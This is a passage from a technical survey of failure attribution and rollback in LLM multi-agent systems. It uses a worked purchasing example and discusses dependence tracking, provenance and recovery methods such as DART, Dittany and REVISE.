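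No person checked the annotations, and the annotator rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the records. The biggest limitation for orphaned actions is that no agent touched a shared or third-party system in 92 of the 95 runs. The 35 runs therefore show how often restoring is enough when almost nothing has left the system. That share is presumably lower for agents that place orders and write to customers.

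### Finding the origin

A rollback has to begin at the origin of the error, but people usually notice a symptom instead. Searching for the agent and step responsible is called *failure attribution*. Most methods look for the decisive error, which they define more strictly than Zhao and colleagues do, as the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the decisive error from *carriers*, steps that only pass on an earlier error. In the example, R's misreading is the decisive error and A's instruction to B is a carrier.

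One approach maps which steps used which earlier results. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), divides a run into subtasks and has a model write down what each should have achieved. It then works backwards through the subtasks that fell short and rules out steps that only inherited an error or whose error the agents later corrected.

A map alone isn't enough to identify which agent went wrong, because an agent can misuse a correct source. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, but an agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. BLADE therefore checks at selected handoffs whether the receiver used its source faithfully. Adding these checks to the map raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

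The table gives Who&When results for methods that didn't have the correct answer to the task. Long runs have a median of about 33 steps and short ones about 10.

| Method | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| CHIEF, Wang, Wu and colleagues | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| BLADE, Guo and colleagues | 59% | 31% | 67% | 54% |

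*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result on all 184 runs together. Using GLM-5.2, the method identified the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%, and came within three steps in 71.7%. When the same model was simply asked to read the whole run and name the step, it was right in 17.9%. Small differences between methods mean little here, since the 3.45-point gain that Liao and colleagues report on the long runs amounts to two runs out of 58.

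*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the faulty step, because a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent. But the agent's identity is less useful for rollback, because an operator who knows only that R was at fault can't tell how much of R's 40 minutes of work to discard.

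Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders created its 12,326 failed runs by inserting a single error into each of a set of successful ones. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300. But inserted errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a word-counting classifier that looks at one step at a time, so it can't compare a claim with earlier steps. On two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps from the agent's reasoning. On another collection, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Scores on natural failures are probably the better guide to what an operator can expect.

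Wang and colleagues compared where they placed the origin of each failure with Who&When's human labels in 88 runs. Their origin was earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. It was usually earlier because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. If their annotator was right, a method that matched the human labels perfectly would still start the rollback too late in 42% of these runs.

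A failure may also have more than one origin. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of their 95 runs, and eight of these faults were in the harness. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) looks for all the errors in a run and uses patterns from other runs to predict which kinds tend to follow which. It tests some of these links by repairing an earlier error, holding the tools' outputs fixed, and checking whether the later one disappears. Identifying both the kind of error and its location is still very hard. With the open model GPT-oss-120B, EDGE scored 9.5% on this for question-answering runs and zero for software runs. If two errors are independent, a rollback from one leaves the other in place, so the operator has to remove everything that followed from either.

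### Dating the error too late or too early

Suppose that at minute 40 the operator has only an invoice for 10,500 euros, against a budget of 6,000. A's instruction to buy, sent at minute 22, looks like the mistake. The rollback algorithm then restores A to minute 20 and B and C to minute 0, and doesn't roll back R. This leaves no orphan messages, and it discards less than the correct rollback would, since R keeps all its work and A keeps 20 minutes of its own.

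But A still has the 12-euro price, which arrived at minute 19. A sends the same instruction again, and B, which has no record of its first order, places a second one. Unless the supplier spots the duplicate, it now has orders for 1,000 parts totalling 21,000 euros. Cutting A's context just before minute 22 would have the same result. A cut can therefore be consistent and still contain the error.

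Now suppose the operator blames the supplier list, which R sent at minute 7. If the harness can cut contexts anywhere, R goes back to before minute 7 instead of 17, and A to before minute 8 instead of 19. B and C go back no further than they would with the right date. The extra cost is ten minutes of R's sound work and eleven of A's, and the wrong price is gone. (With the example's original checkpoints there would be no extra cost, because the domino effect sends everyone to minute 0 anyway.)

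This suggests going back somewhat further than the step an attribution method names. If the method blames step $s$ and the operator cuts $k$ steps earlier, the expected cost is roughly

$$C(k) = L \cdot P(\text{origin earlier than } s-k) + w\,k$$

where $L$ is the cost of leaving the error in and $w$ the cost of redoing one step. Take DeFA's results and assume the worst case, in which every miss dates the error too late. The chance of leaving the error in is then 47% for a cut at the named step and 28% for a cut three steps earlier. Going back the three steps is worth it if leaving the error in costs more than about 16 redone steps. A second order for 10,500 euros costs far more than that.

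The formula doesn't account for sound actions that have already taken effect outside the system. If A had paid for a sample part at minute 10, rolling A back to minute 8 would also remove the decision behind that payment. The payment would become an orphaned action even though nothing was wrong with it.

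## What it means for an action to depend on a bad message

Suppose the operator has traced the error to R's misreading and knows that m4, the message giving the price as 12 euros, was wrong. The operator must then find the actions that depend on m4. Some of A's actions after minute 19 may have had nothing to do with the price, while B and C acted on the price without seeing m4. There are at least four ways to define dependence, and each gives a different set of actions.

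### Four definitions

For a bad message $m$ and a later action $a$, dependence could mean any of these:

1. *Happened-before*: $m$ arrived before $a$ in Lamport's order, so it could have affected $a$.
2. *Exposure*: $m$ was in the context from which the model produced $a$.
3. *Use*: the model drew on the content of $m$ to produce $a$.
4. *But-for*: $a$ would have been different without $m$.

Happened-before, exposure and use all pass from one agent to the next. B never saw m4, but it acted on an instruction that A wrote using m4, so all three connect B's order to m4. But-for dependence doesn't chain like this. Suppose A would have bought from the same supplier even at the right price of 21 euros. The right price would have changed A's instruction, and B wouldn't have ordered anything without an instruction. But B would still have placed the same order for 500 parts if A had seen the right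 price.

"Without $m$" is also ambiguous. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that delete, replace or neutralise an event, then run the agents again from that point. If the operator deleted m4, A would still be waiting for a price, and almost everything afterwards would be different. Replacing 12 with 21 is closer to what the operator wants, so this section uses that comparison.

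Three more actions show where the definitions differ. At minute 21, A requests a safety certificate from every supplier on its list. At minute 24, it flags the purchase for audit, as the company does with every purchase over 5,000 euros. At minute 35, C tells a second customer the opening hours, using an empty context the harness started for that customer. Assume also that if A had received the real price, it would have switched to another supplier on the list, which charges 15 euros.

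| Action | Happened-before | Exposure | Use | But-for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A asks for certificates (21) | yes | yes | no | no |
| A tells B to buy (22) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A flags the purchase (24) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B orders 500 parts (28) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C sends the quote (33) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C gives the opening hours (35) | yes | no | no | no |

A used the wrong price to work out that the purchase would cost 6,000 euros. The other supplier would have charged 7,500, so A would have raised the flag anyway.

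The but-for definition can mark actions that the use definition leaves out, although it looks like the narrowest definition in the table. *Always-On Agents* warns that stored records can distract a model or bias its choice of tools. If a long, irrelevant message made A overlook a delivery date, A's next action would depend on that message in the but-for sense, even though A used none of its content.

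### Recording what reached an agent

Happened-before takes the least overhead to record. Each agent keeps a *vector clock*, a list of counters with one for every agent in the group. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. For each agent, the receiver keeps the larger of its own count and the one in the message. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses these clocks to check rules about a group of agents while the agents run.

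In the example, R's misreading was its fourth event, after it had received m1, sent m2 and received m3. Sending m4 was its fifth. When C wrote the quote, its counter for R stood at 5, so the misreading happened before the quote. A's counter for R at minute 15 was only 2, so whatever A was doing then could not have depended on the misreading. Comparing counters doesn't require reading the messages, but it also can't rule out that C's reply about the opening hours depended on the misreading.

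To track exposure, the harness has to record what was in the context at each model call. It already assembles that context, so it mostly just has to save the list. Shared files need more care because their contents change between versions. Databases use a *read set*, the items an operation read and their versions, and a *write set*, the items it changed. If A's cost sheet went wrong in version 7, the operator needs to know who read version 7, since someone who read only version 6 was not exposed to the error.

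*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) reconstructs read sets without the agents' help, using a server that holds shared entries and logs which version of each entry an agent fetches. In Khan's example, two agents read version 3 of a database description, and a third agent then changes the kind of database it specifies. When one of the first two tries to save its work, the server rejects it because version 3 is out of date. Khan built the log to stop agents from saving outdated work, but an operator could also use it afterwards to find every agent that fetched a bad version.

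The log has to cover the whole session. In one set of coding tasks, agents fetched the entry in the same step for only 26.1% of their references to shared entries. For the rest, they relied on what was already in their conversations. In another experiment, 99.8% of the entries that agents said they had used appeared somewhere in the session's log.

Even a perfect read set can mark almost every agent as dependent on a bad message. Khan had four agents plan a data pipeline, with each agent writing one component and reading all four. With the version check switched off, 590 of 639 saves came from agents that had read a version of another agent's component that was no longer current. In a group like this, one bad entry soon reaches every agent's context, whether or not the agent uses it.

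Agents can also affect each other through outside systems. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) defines one effect as depending on another if an agent produced the first "having observed" the second, which is close to exposure. In its example, one branch of a workflow reserves a room, another sends invitations naming that room, and the first then cancels the reservation. To connect the invitations to the reservation, the harness needs a stable identifier for the reservation that it can recognise when another agent sees it. The standard annotations in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools, can't fully express this.

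### Recording what an agent used

A had received the wrong price when it asked for the certificates, but it did not use the price to make that request. To clear the request, the operator needs evidence that the price was not used.

The obvious way to find out which messages an action depended on is to ask the agent. When Khan had agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, list the shared entries they had used at each step, they listed too many. In a sample of 400 cases, a model acting as judge rejected 32% of the claimed uses, and a human annotator rejected 49%. The judge and the human both gave a clear yes or no in only 93 cases, so whether an agent used an entry is evidently hard to judge, even for someone reading the output with written instructions.

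Khan also tried to detect use from the agents' output. Searching their recent text for entry names found only 7% of the uses the agents had reported, since an agent can use an entry without naming it. Separate models that read the output found 59% to 77% of the reported uses. Some of the uses these models missed may never have happened, given how much the agents over-claimed.

Another approach is to record each fact's sources when an agent stores it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every record in a shared memory a source and links to the records it came from. When someone withdraws a record, MemTX follows the links forward to its descendants. It revokes beliefs, quarantines summaries until someone can rebuild them from sound sources, and either marks tool actions for compensation or logs them as irreversible.

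Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million states of a small version of the system and found none in which a withdrawn record still had an active descendant. The result covers only recorded links. If A calculates a total from R's price and stores it without a source, MemTX will never find the total.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with the same condition. Without a repair that follows the links, agents remained exposed to between 69.8% and 94.3% of the invalid memories. MemoRepair reduced this to zero when it had a complete record of what had influenced what.

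Correcting only the original fact isn't enough if an outdated conclusion based on it remains in memory. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected a source fact but left such a conclusion in an agent's memory. The agent then answered 90.7% of questions correctly, compared with 99.6% after they removed the conclusion too.

Summaries make this harder because they combine many facts. If A's summary contains the supplier list, the delivery dates and the price, and the harness stores it as one block with one list of sources, a wrong price puts the whole block in doubt. Chae and colleagues point out that if each claim has its own sources, the harness can withdraw the price and keep the delivery dates. If the summary has no sources, the harness can fall back on exposure and treat everything A summarised after minute 19 as suspect.

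Existing memory formats offer limited help. *MemShift* (2026) compares three formats for moving memories between systems. All three record a memory's source, but only one can record which version of a source document the memory came from. That field is optional, and the format has no rule that invalidates the memory when the document changes.

*Always-On Agents* proposes a stricter requirement, called *rollback traceability*, that every action should carry a link to the records that justified it. If a record later proves bad, the operator can then get a finite list of decisions and outside effects to repair. The harness has to save the link when the agent acts, because the agent may have summarised its context or deleted the record by the time someone finds the error.

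The link from B's order would lead to A's instruction, and from there to m4. Few systems could follow this chain. Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 have a rollback mechanism, and none of those reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used. Fewer still can reverse an outside effect, because some of the 27 only restore stored facts or unwind a half-finished workflow. The researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, though they describe their counts as estimates for the works they selected, not for the whole field. Many more of the surveyed works, 153, deal with where stored information came from. Many systems apparently keep some record of sources but use it to explain past behaviour, not to find what now needs repair.

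Without such records, an operator can try to reconstruct the links from ordinary logs. CHIEF, the attribution method by Wang, Wu and colleagues, has a model extract each step's inputs and outputs and connect them. Its low accuracy in finding the faulty step is a reason for caution about these links, although it doesn't directly measure how many were right.

### Testing what would have been different

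The usual but-for test is to rewind a run, change the suspect message and continue from there. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) keeps everything before the change fixed and regenerates everything after it. The harness needs the full context at that point, the same model and settings, and a safe substitute for any tool that would act on the outside world. Without the substitute, testing whether B's order depended on the message could place a second order.

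Model calls are partly random, so one rerun proves little. B might have ordered a different quantity on a second try even with the same price in its context. What matters is the change in probability:

$$\Delta = P(a \mid \text{price is } 12) - P(a \mid \text{price is } 21)$$

If B places the same order in nine of ten reruns when the price is 12 euros and in eight of ten when it is 21, there is no good evidence that the price made a difference. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by generating a step repeatedly and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This multiplies the computation required, which is one reason *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) tries to predict which events matter most without rerunning anything.

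These methods mostly test whether a change would have altered the final result. An operator looking for orphaned actions needs to know whether it would have altered each action. If the part didn't fit, correcting the price wouldn't have saved the purchase, but it would have led B to order from a different supplier.

Comparing recorded values can't replace the test. Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* looks for cases where an agent read a value that another agent then changed. Khan accepts that the first agent might have written the same thing if it had read the new value. The paper's proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the same inputs always produce the same output.

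### Facts with two sources

The but-for test has a more basic problem when two sources support the same fact. Suppose R told A that the part was in stock, and an email from the supplier independently said the same. Removing either one alone would not change A's decision, so under the but-for test the decision depends on neither. That's harmless if only one of them is wrong. But if the operator withdraws R's message today and the email tomorrow, A's decision has no support left, and there is no recorded link through which anyone could find it.

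One solution is to test combinations of messages. A *Shapley value* averages the difference a message makes over every order in which the messages could have been added. R's message comes first in half of the orders, where it persuades A, and second in the other half, where it adds nothing. It and the email therefore each get a value of one half. *Causal Agent Replay* estimates these values for agent runs. An exact calculation for ten messages would require several reruns for each of 1,024 combinations.

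Chae and colleagues suggest recording a *certificate* instead, a set of sources that is enough by itself to guarantee the conclusion. If $x$ is the list of source values and $f$ the rule that turns them into a conclusion, a set $S$ is a certificate when, for every other possible list $z$,

$$z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x)$$

As long as the sources in $S$ keep their values, changes to the other sources cannot change the conclusion. Here the email alone is a certificate. If the operator withdraws R's message, A's conclusion stands. If the operator withdraws the email, the harness reopens the conclusion, and A looks at all its sources again. If R's message is still good, A keeps the conclusion and records R's message as the new certificate. If R's message later fails too, the harness reopens the conclusion again.

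They tested this in 50 simulated episodes. In each one, a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored yes-or-no conclusions, some of which built on earlier ones. The researchers corrected each wrong fact 20 steps after it arrived. Only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong. They then used the same stored conclusions to compare several ways of recording links.

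| Links recorded | Wrong conclusions found | Conclusions redone per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Every source the rule required | 100% | 8.2 |
| Sources a model judged to support the conclusion | 98–100% | 5.9–6.0 |
| As many links, chosen at random | 66–68% | 6.2–6.3 |
| But-for sources only | 83–85% | 3.3 |

The model's choices worked because they nearly always included a certificate. But-for links missed about one in six wrong conclusions, mainly those with more support than they needed.

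The record also has to list the facts that supported the answer the agent actually gave. In one episode, the assistant should have concluded that a project was ready to launch but stored "no" by mistake. The recorded sources were the two facts pointing to "no", one of which was wrong. When the researchers corrected that fact, the repair reopened the conclusion and fixed the mistake. If the record had listed the facts supporting the right answer instead, the repair would have missed the mistake.

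Such savings won't necessarily appear everywhere. Asking a model to pick the sources used about 100,000 tokens per episode and saved only about 2,500 tokens of repair work. Many conclusions also need every one of their sources. Changing the unit price, the quantity or the delivery cost changes C's quote, so the certificate has to include all three. In tests on questions that require looking up one fact to find the next, nearly every conclusion downstream of a change also changed. The simulated rules were also written out in full, whereas nobody has written down how A chooses a supplier.

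### When the error leads to no action

Suppose R had instead wrongly reported that the supplier was out of stock. A would have dropped the supplier and B would have ordered nothing, so there would be no order to mark as dependent under any definition. If the harness logs A's decision to drop the supplier, the operator can mark that decision, but only a rerun would show which order is missing.

An agent's silence can also cause another agent to act. Say B has a standing instruction to buy from an expensive regular supplier if it hears nothing from A by minute 30. B places that order because A said nothing, and A said nothing because of R's error. But no message connects A to B, so exposure, use and even happened-before all fail to link the order to the error. A but-for test would find the link, provided the operator reran the whole group and not just B. A simpler fix is to make A send "nothing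 to buy" explicitly, so that the records contain a message from A to B.

### Marking too much or too little

Marking a sound action discards good work, and missing a bad one leaves an orphaned action standing. If $p$ is the probability that an action really depends on the error, $w$ the cost of wrongly undoing it and $L$ the cost of wrongly leaving it, marking it is worthwhile when

$$pL > (1-p)\,w \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p > \frac{w}{w+L}$$

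For text in a context, $w$ is usually tiny. If redoing a step costs ten cents and leaving the error in costs 100 euros, it makes sense to discard the step even when the probability that it contains the error is one in a thousand. Exposure is a good definition here because it doesn't require judging what the model was doing with the text.

Actions outside the system are different because undoing a sound one can itself do damage. If cancelling a good order costs 500 euros and leaving a bad one costs 1,500, the operator should be at least 25% sure that the order is bad before cancelling it. In a group where every agent reads every message, the fact that an agent read the bad message doesn't justify that much confidence.

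But the operator can mark an action without undoing it. The operator could use exposure to list actions, then look more closely at the outside actions on the list. In the example, that list contains the certificate requests, the audit flag, the order and the quote, but only the order and the quote need correcting.

If the harness cuts A's context just before minute 19 to remove the price, it also removes A's record of requesting the certificates at minute 21. Unless someone restores that record, A may ask every supplier again.

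## How far a rollback must spread

The definitions of dependence give the operator a list of actions that may rest on the wrong price. The operator still has to decide how much of that list to undo. Existing systems follow one of four rules, or some mixture of them:

1. Restart everything from the beginning.
2. Roll back every dependent.
3. Keep any dependent whose result still passes its own checks.
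4. Refuse to roll back one step on its own once committed work has used its output.

The table applies each rule at minute 40, assuming that the operator has found R's misreading and that the harness can cut contexts anywhere.

| Rule | Agents' work discarded | The order for 500 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Restart everything | All of it | Stands, and B places another |
| Roll back every dependent | R's from 17, A's from 19, B's from 23, C's from 31 | Stands, but B's context no longer mentions it |
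| Keep what passes its checks | The price, the instruction to buy and the quote | Stands, and B's context still mentions it |
| Refuse a local rollback | None at first, then all of it | Stands, and B places another |

The supplier has the order under all four rules, and only compensation, such as a cancellation, can change that. The rules differ in how much good work the agents lose and in whether B buys the parts twice.

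### Restart everything

A restart clears all of the agents' contexts, so it removes the wrong price from them even if nobody recorded what depended on what or knows when the error occurred.

More selective rollback methods fall back on a restart when their records are incomplete. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system for users who change their instructions while agents are still working. The system normally redoes only the steps the change affects. If its records are incomplete, it redoes everything after the earliest conflict, or the whole job. In all 48 test cases without detailed records, it did the equivalent of a full restart.

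In the same tests, REVISE made 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart did on an application built with LangGraph. On LLMCompiler, which plans tool calls so that they can run in parallel, it made 40.6% fewer calls but saved only 7.9% of the tokens, so the calls it avoided must have been short.

Repeated outside actions are a much bigger problem than wasted calls. Given the correct price, A would switch to the supplier that charges 15 euros. B, with an empty context, would then order another 500 parts from that supplier. The company would owe 10,500 euros for the first order and 7,500 for the second, and would have twice the parts it needs. Neither supplier could spot the duplicate, because each would see only one order. C would also send a new quote to a customer who had already accepted the old one.

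### Roll back every dependent

Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* gives an exact definition of what goes wrong when a rollback stops too soon. A history contains a *causal cascade* if a surviving operation has an aborted predecessor:

$$\exists\, j, p:\quad p \in \text{preds}(j) \;\wedge\; \text{aborted}(p) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{aborted}(j)$$

An operation here consists of a read, a model call and a write. The set $\text{preds}(j)$ contains every operation whose committed writes $j$ observed, directly or through other operations. A causal cascade is what remains when a rollback has not spread far enough. For example, one would occur if the operator aborted R's misreading ($p$) but left B's order ($j$) alone.

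An earlier version of the definition flagged any read of a value that no surviving operation had written. This included harmless reads, such as reads of values that existed before the agents started. Khan keeps this version for logs that don't record predecessors, where its errors tend to be false alarms.

Khan's runtime, the program that carries out the agents' reads and writes, prevents causal cascades in two ways. An operation can commit only if the values it read are still current and none of its predecessors has aborted. When an operation aborts, the runtime also aborts every operation that lists it as a predecessor. Each operation's list includes indirect predecessors, so the runtime can find all the dependent operations in one pass.

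Khan proved that this design can never reach a state with a causal cascade, and that an executable version follows the design. Verus, a tool for verifying programs, checked both proofs. Khan also generated 3,000 chains of two, three or five operations and aborted the first operation in each. Every chain ended in a causal cascade without the runtime's rule, but none did with it, because the runtime had aborted everything downstream.

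Khan also tested live agents in 200 sessions with each of three small models. In each session, a planner wrote a one-line plan for an ambiguous ticket, an executor read the plan and wrote a result, and a supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. The supervisor retracted 31 plans with GPT-4o-mini, 89 with Llama 3.2 and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 120 sessions with a retracted plan, the runtime also removed the executor's result. When Khan replayed those sessions without the rule, the result remained every time.

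As Khan acknowledges, the 120 successes were certain in advance, because the executor counted as dependent on the plan once it had read it. They show that the mechanism runs with real agents. The rollback discarded the executor's work in 120 of the 600 sessions, and the paper doesn't report how many of those results would have been right anyway.

Most deployed agents don't meet the paper's assumption that the same inputs always produce the same output. The proof about cascades doesn't rely on this assumption, because it concerns which operations read from which, regardless of what the model then wrote. The assumption matters for the further conclusion that an agent would have written something different if it had read something different.

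Khan tested that conclusion on recorded runs in which an agent had read a shared entry before anyone filled it in. Khan supplied the missing value and ran the agent again. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33. The editor's decision changed in none of 100, because the editor was writing a definition that didn't draw on the entry. Rolling back every reader would have discarded all the editor's results for no benefit, and such waste is the main objection to the rule.

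More detailed records reduce unnecessary rework. REVISE records which fields each step read, including fields that only determined which step came next. If a user changes the budget, a step that read only the travel dates doesn't have to be redone. This saved between 31.3% and 43.6% of model calls compared with using the same records to redo everything after the earliest conflict. But on LangGraph, the median job finished only 5.9% sooner, because much of the avoided work would have run in parallel with other steps.

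It is less clear how often real jobs divide into independent parts. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users sent to coding agents in the middle of a task, and judged 20 of them to be real changes of instruction. In 13 of the 20, the agent would have had to redo the whole job or everything after some point. Another six seemed to leave an independent branch untouched, though the logs didn't contain enough detail to confirm it.

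Rolling back only the recorded dependents can also discard too little. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) built dependency graphs from agents' recorded reads, changed some facts and compared selective repair with redoing everything. With GPT-6.1 Sol, both methods produced a fully correct plan every time, and selective repair cost an estimated 4.0% less. With GPT-6 Luna, selective repair was right in 84.8% of cases, against 99.6% for redoing everything, a risk that a 4% saving hardly justifies.

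One cause is that recorded reads leave out alternatives the agent never looked at. When the price was 12 euros, A had no reason to check what the other supplier charged, so no record links that supplier's price to the purchase. A good repair still has to consider that price.

### Keep what still passes its checks

A dependent can be sound even if its source was wrong, as A's request for safety certificates was.

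*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to a database algorithm called Delete and Rederive, which first deletes everything that might depend on a changed fact, then restores whatever the remaining facts still support. The algorithm needs known rules for deriving one fact from another, which agents seldom have. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) adapts the idea to an agent with a faulty memory. Its method traces everything downstream of the memory, keeps any step that a trusted source independently supports, and re-runs the affected steps that bear on the answer.

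*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) judges a result by whether it meets the needs of later steps. Before a run, Dittany breaks the user's request into subtasks and draws a *contribution graph*. Each node is a result that a subtask should produce, and each edge leads from a result to a subtask that uses it. Every result has acceptance conditions, drawn from the user's requirements and the needs of the steps that will use it. Ordinary code checks formats, sums and references to source records, while a model checks conditions that require judgement.

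In the paper's example, agents plan a trip for a family of five on a budget of $3,000. They choose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each choice passes its own checks, but together they cost $3,600. Dittany keeps the route and the transport, which leaves $2,280 for lodging. None of the places already found is both cheap enough and suitable for a family, so Dittany adds a new search to the plan. The final trip costs $2,700. Restoring the agent that combined the choices would not have helped, because it would have had the same list of lodgings.

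If a later check invalidates a result that Dittany had accepted, Dittany also rechecks finished work that used that result and keeps any that still meets its conditions.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 30 open-source applications, five from each of six toolkits, with 300 tasks per application. The table covers all 9,000 tasks. The token counts are partly estimates.

| Method | Response to a failure | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) |
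|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | None | 58.01% | 318 |
| Reflexion | Tries again with a written critique of the last attempt | 63.48% | 495 |
| Iterative rollback | Restores the latest checkpoint before the failure, then earlier ones | 58.21% | 431 |
| Dittany | Keeps accepted results and repairs or adds the rest | 84.76% | 375 |

Iterative rollback did almost no better than leaving the failures alone. Much of the difference between the methods probably comes from their different checks and from the many tasks that failed because something was missing, rather than from how far each method went back. Of 279 stock reports that lacked a required volatility figure, Dittany corrected 276 and iterative rollback corrected five. The agents already had the prices needed to calculate the figure, so going back to a checkpoint helped only if the agent then did the calculation.

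Variants of Dittany with the same checks give better evidence on how far recovery must reach. The full version can correct the current step and can also change the plan by adding steps or revising unfinished parts. The variant that could only correct the current step solved 52.54% of the tasks, fewer than with no recovery, while the one that could only change the plan solved 69.17%.

Results varied a lot between applications. On the five LangGraph applications, iterative rollback solved 80.33% of tasks and Dittany 77.33%. In four of the 30 applications, Dittany did slightly worse than no recovery, and it failed 431 tasks that the agents had solved without it. Its checks missed about a fifth of the runs that contained a failure. When they miss a failure, a wrong result can count as accepted under this rule, and later repairs then build on it.

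This could happen in the example if each check compared a result only with the message before it. A's instruction would pass because 500 parts at 12 euros do cost 6,000, B's order because it matches the instruction, and C's quote because it follows from the cost. All three would meet their conditions but still be wrong, because the real price is 21 euros. If the harness instead repeated the checks using the real price, all three would fail, while the supplier list, the certificate requests and the audit flag would still pass. The but-for definition would leave those same actions alone.

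Even correct checks can miss results worth changing. Suppose the company's only condition is that the purchase costs less than 12,000 euros. At the real price, the order costs 10,500 euros and passes, though A would have saved 3,000 euros by using the other supplier. Such a check shows that a result is acceptable, but not that the agent would still choose it. That is often good enough for a paragraph in a report, but whether it is good enough for an order depends on whether the saving exceeds the cost of cancelling.

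### Refuse once committed work has used the output

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a scheduling assistant that has two subtasks. The first checks three people's calendars and proposes meeting times. The second picks a time and sends the invitations. The first subtask then turns out to have used an out-of-date copy of a calendar. The software can easily restore that subtask and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, for a time that may not be on the new list.

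DART is a recovery system for agents whose software defines a fixed set of states and the permitted moves between them. It will restore a failed subtask only to a point that meets four conditions:

- *Decidable*: the software can tell exactly which run of which subtask failed.
- *Closed*: the subtask had reached a complete handoff, with no choice left open.
- *Separable*: running again from there doesn't reopen other subtasks.
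- *Controllable*: the policy on outside effects allows a return to that point.

DART then checks for committed work that used the output. If $W(p)$ is everything that subtask $p$ may have written and $R(q)$ everything that subtask $q$ may have read, DART treats $q$ as a dependent of $p$ when

$$W(p) \cap R(q) \neq \emptyset$$

If such a $q$ has committed, DART does not roll back $p$ alone. The two sets come from declared inputs and outputs and deliberately include too much, so DART will sometimes reject a rollback that would have been safe. It uses the latest qualifying checkpoint when it allows a rollback and otherwise reruns the whole task.

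Yang and colleagues compared DART with a plain restore program they built on LangGraph's own checkpoints. In a scheduling task that failed after the agent had submitted its form, the plain restore never succeeded. DART succeeded after repeating one action, while a full rerun succeeded after repeating a median of 25.5 actions. In the other three comparisons, the plain restore succeeded every time and was faster than DART. One of these, a navigation task, also put committed work at risk, so DART's extra checks decided the outcome in only one of the two settings designed to need them.

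The researchers also examined 47 rollback decisions across five kinds of task. DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, seven because of outside effects and five because committed work had used the output. None of the 35 left the task in a wrong state. When the researchers forced through the 12 blocked rollbacks, all 12 did damage. However, they had introduced the failures and written the specifications that defined damage themselves, and no independent reviewers took part.

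DART couldn't have found R's error. It responds to visible failures such as exceptions, timeouts and missing inputs, and the paper leaves silent errors out of its scope. DART would also have missed the out-of-date calendar in the paper's own example unless something else reported the problem. It also relies on people to review the recovery points in advance. In the one timed session, a reviewer took 27 minutes to settle them for the scheduling task. *AgentRewind* objects that agents with open-ended work don't have such fixed points to review.

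The theorem behind the rule is narrower than the rule might suggest. It applies only to policies that roll back a subtask and leave a committed dependent unchanged, not to those that also compensate, invalidate or roll back the dependent. It therefore rules out rolling back R alone, but it does not rule out rolling back R, A, B and C together and cancelling the order.

DART's fallback, a full rerun, is harder to defend because it can repeat actions outside the system. Yang and colleagues describe it as "always safe but wasteful", but it is safe only if nothing has left the system, or if repeating an outside action adds nothing, like setting a thermostat to 20 degrees twice. Once B has ordered the parts, DART would not roll back R, because committed work had used the price. It would instead rerun the purchase and order another 500. In the calendar example, a rerun would send new invitations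 while the old ones stayed in people's calendars.

DART's fallback, a full rerun, is most dangerous in the seven cases where DART blocked a rollback because of outside effects. Outside a test environment, the rerun could repeat those effects. The paper excludes "unrestricted rollback under arbitrary irreversible side effects" from its scope, but it gives no other fallback. REVISE is more careful because it blocks execution if a step has an irreversible effect that nobody has arranged to handle. When DART blocks a rollback, an operator could likewise stop the agents and deal with the order first, instead of letting the rerun start.

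### Where a cascade stops

If an agent rolls back, redoes its work and sends the same message as before, the rollback needn't reach every dependent, because the next agent already has the right input. Simulation researchers have used this idea since the 1980s.

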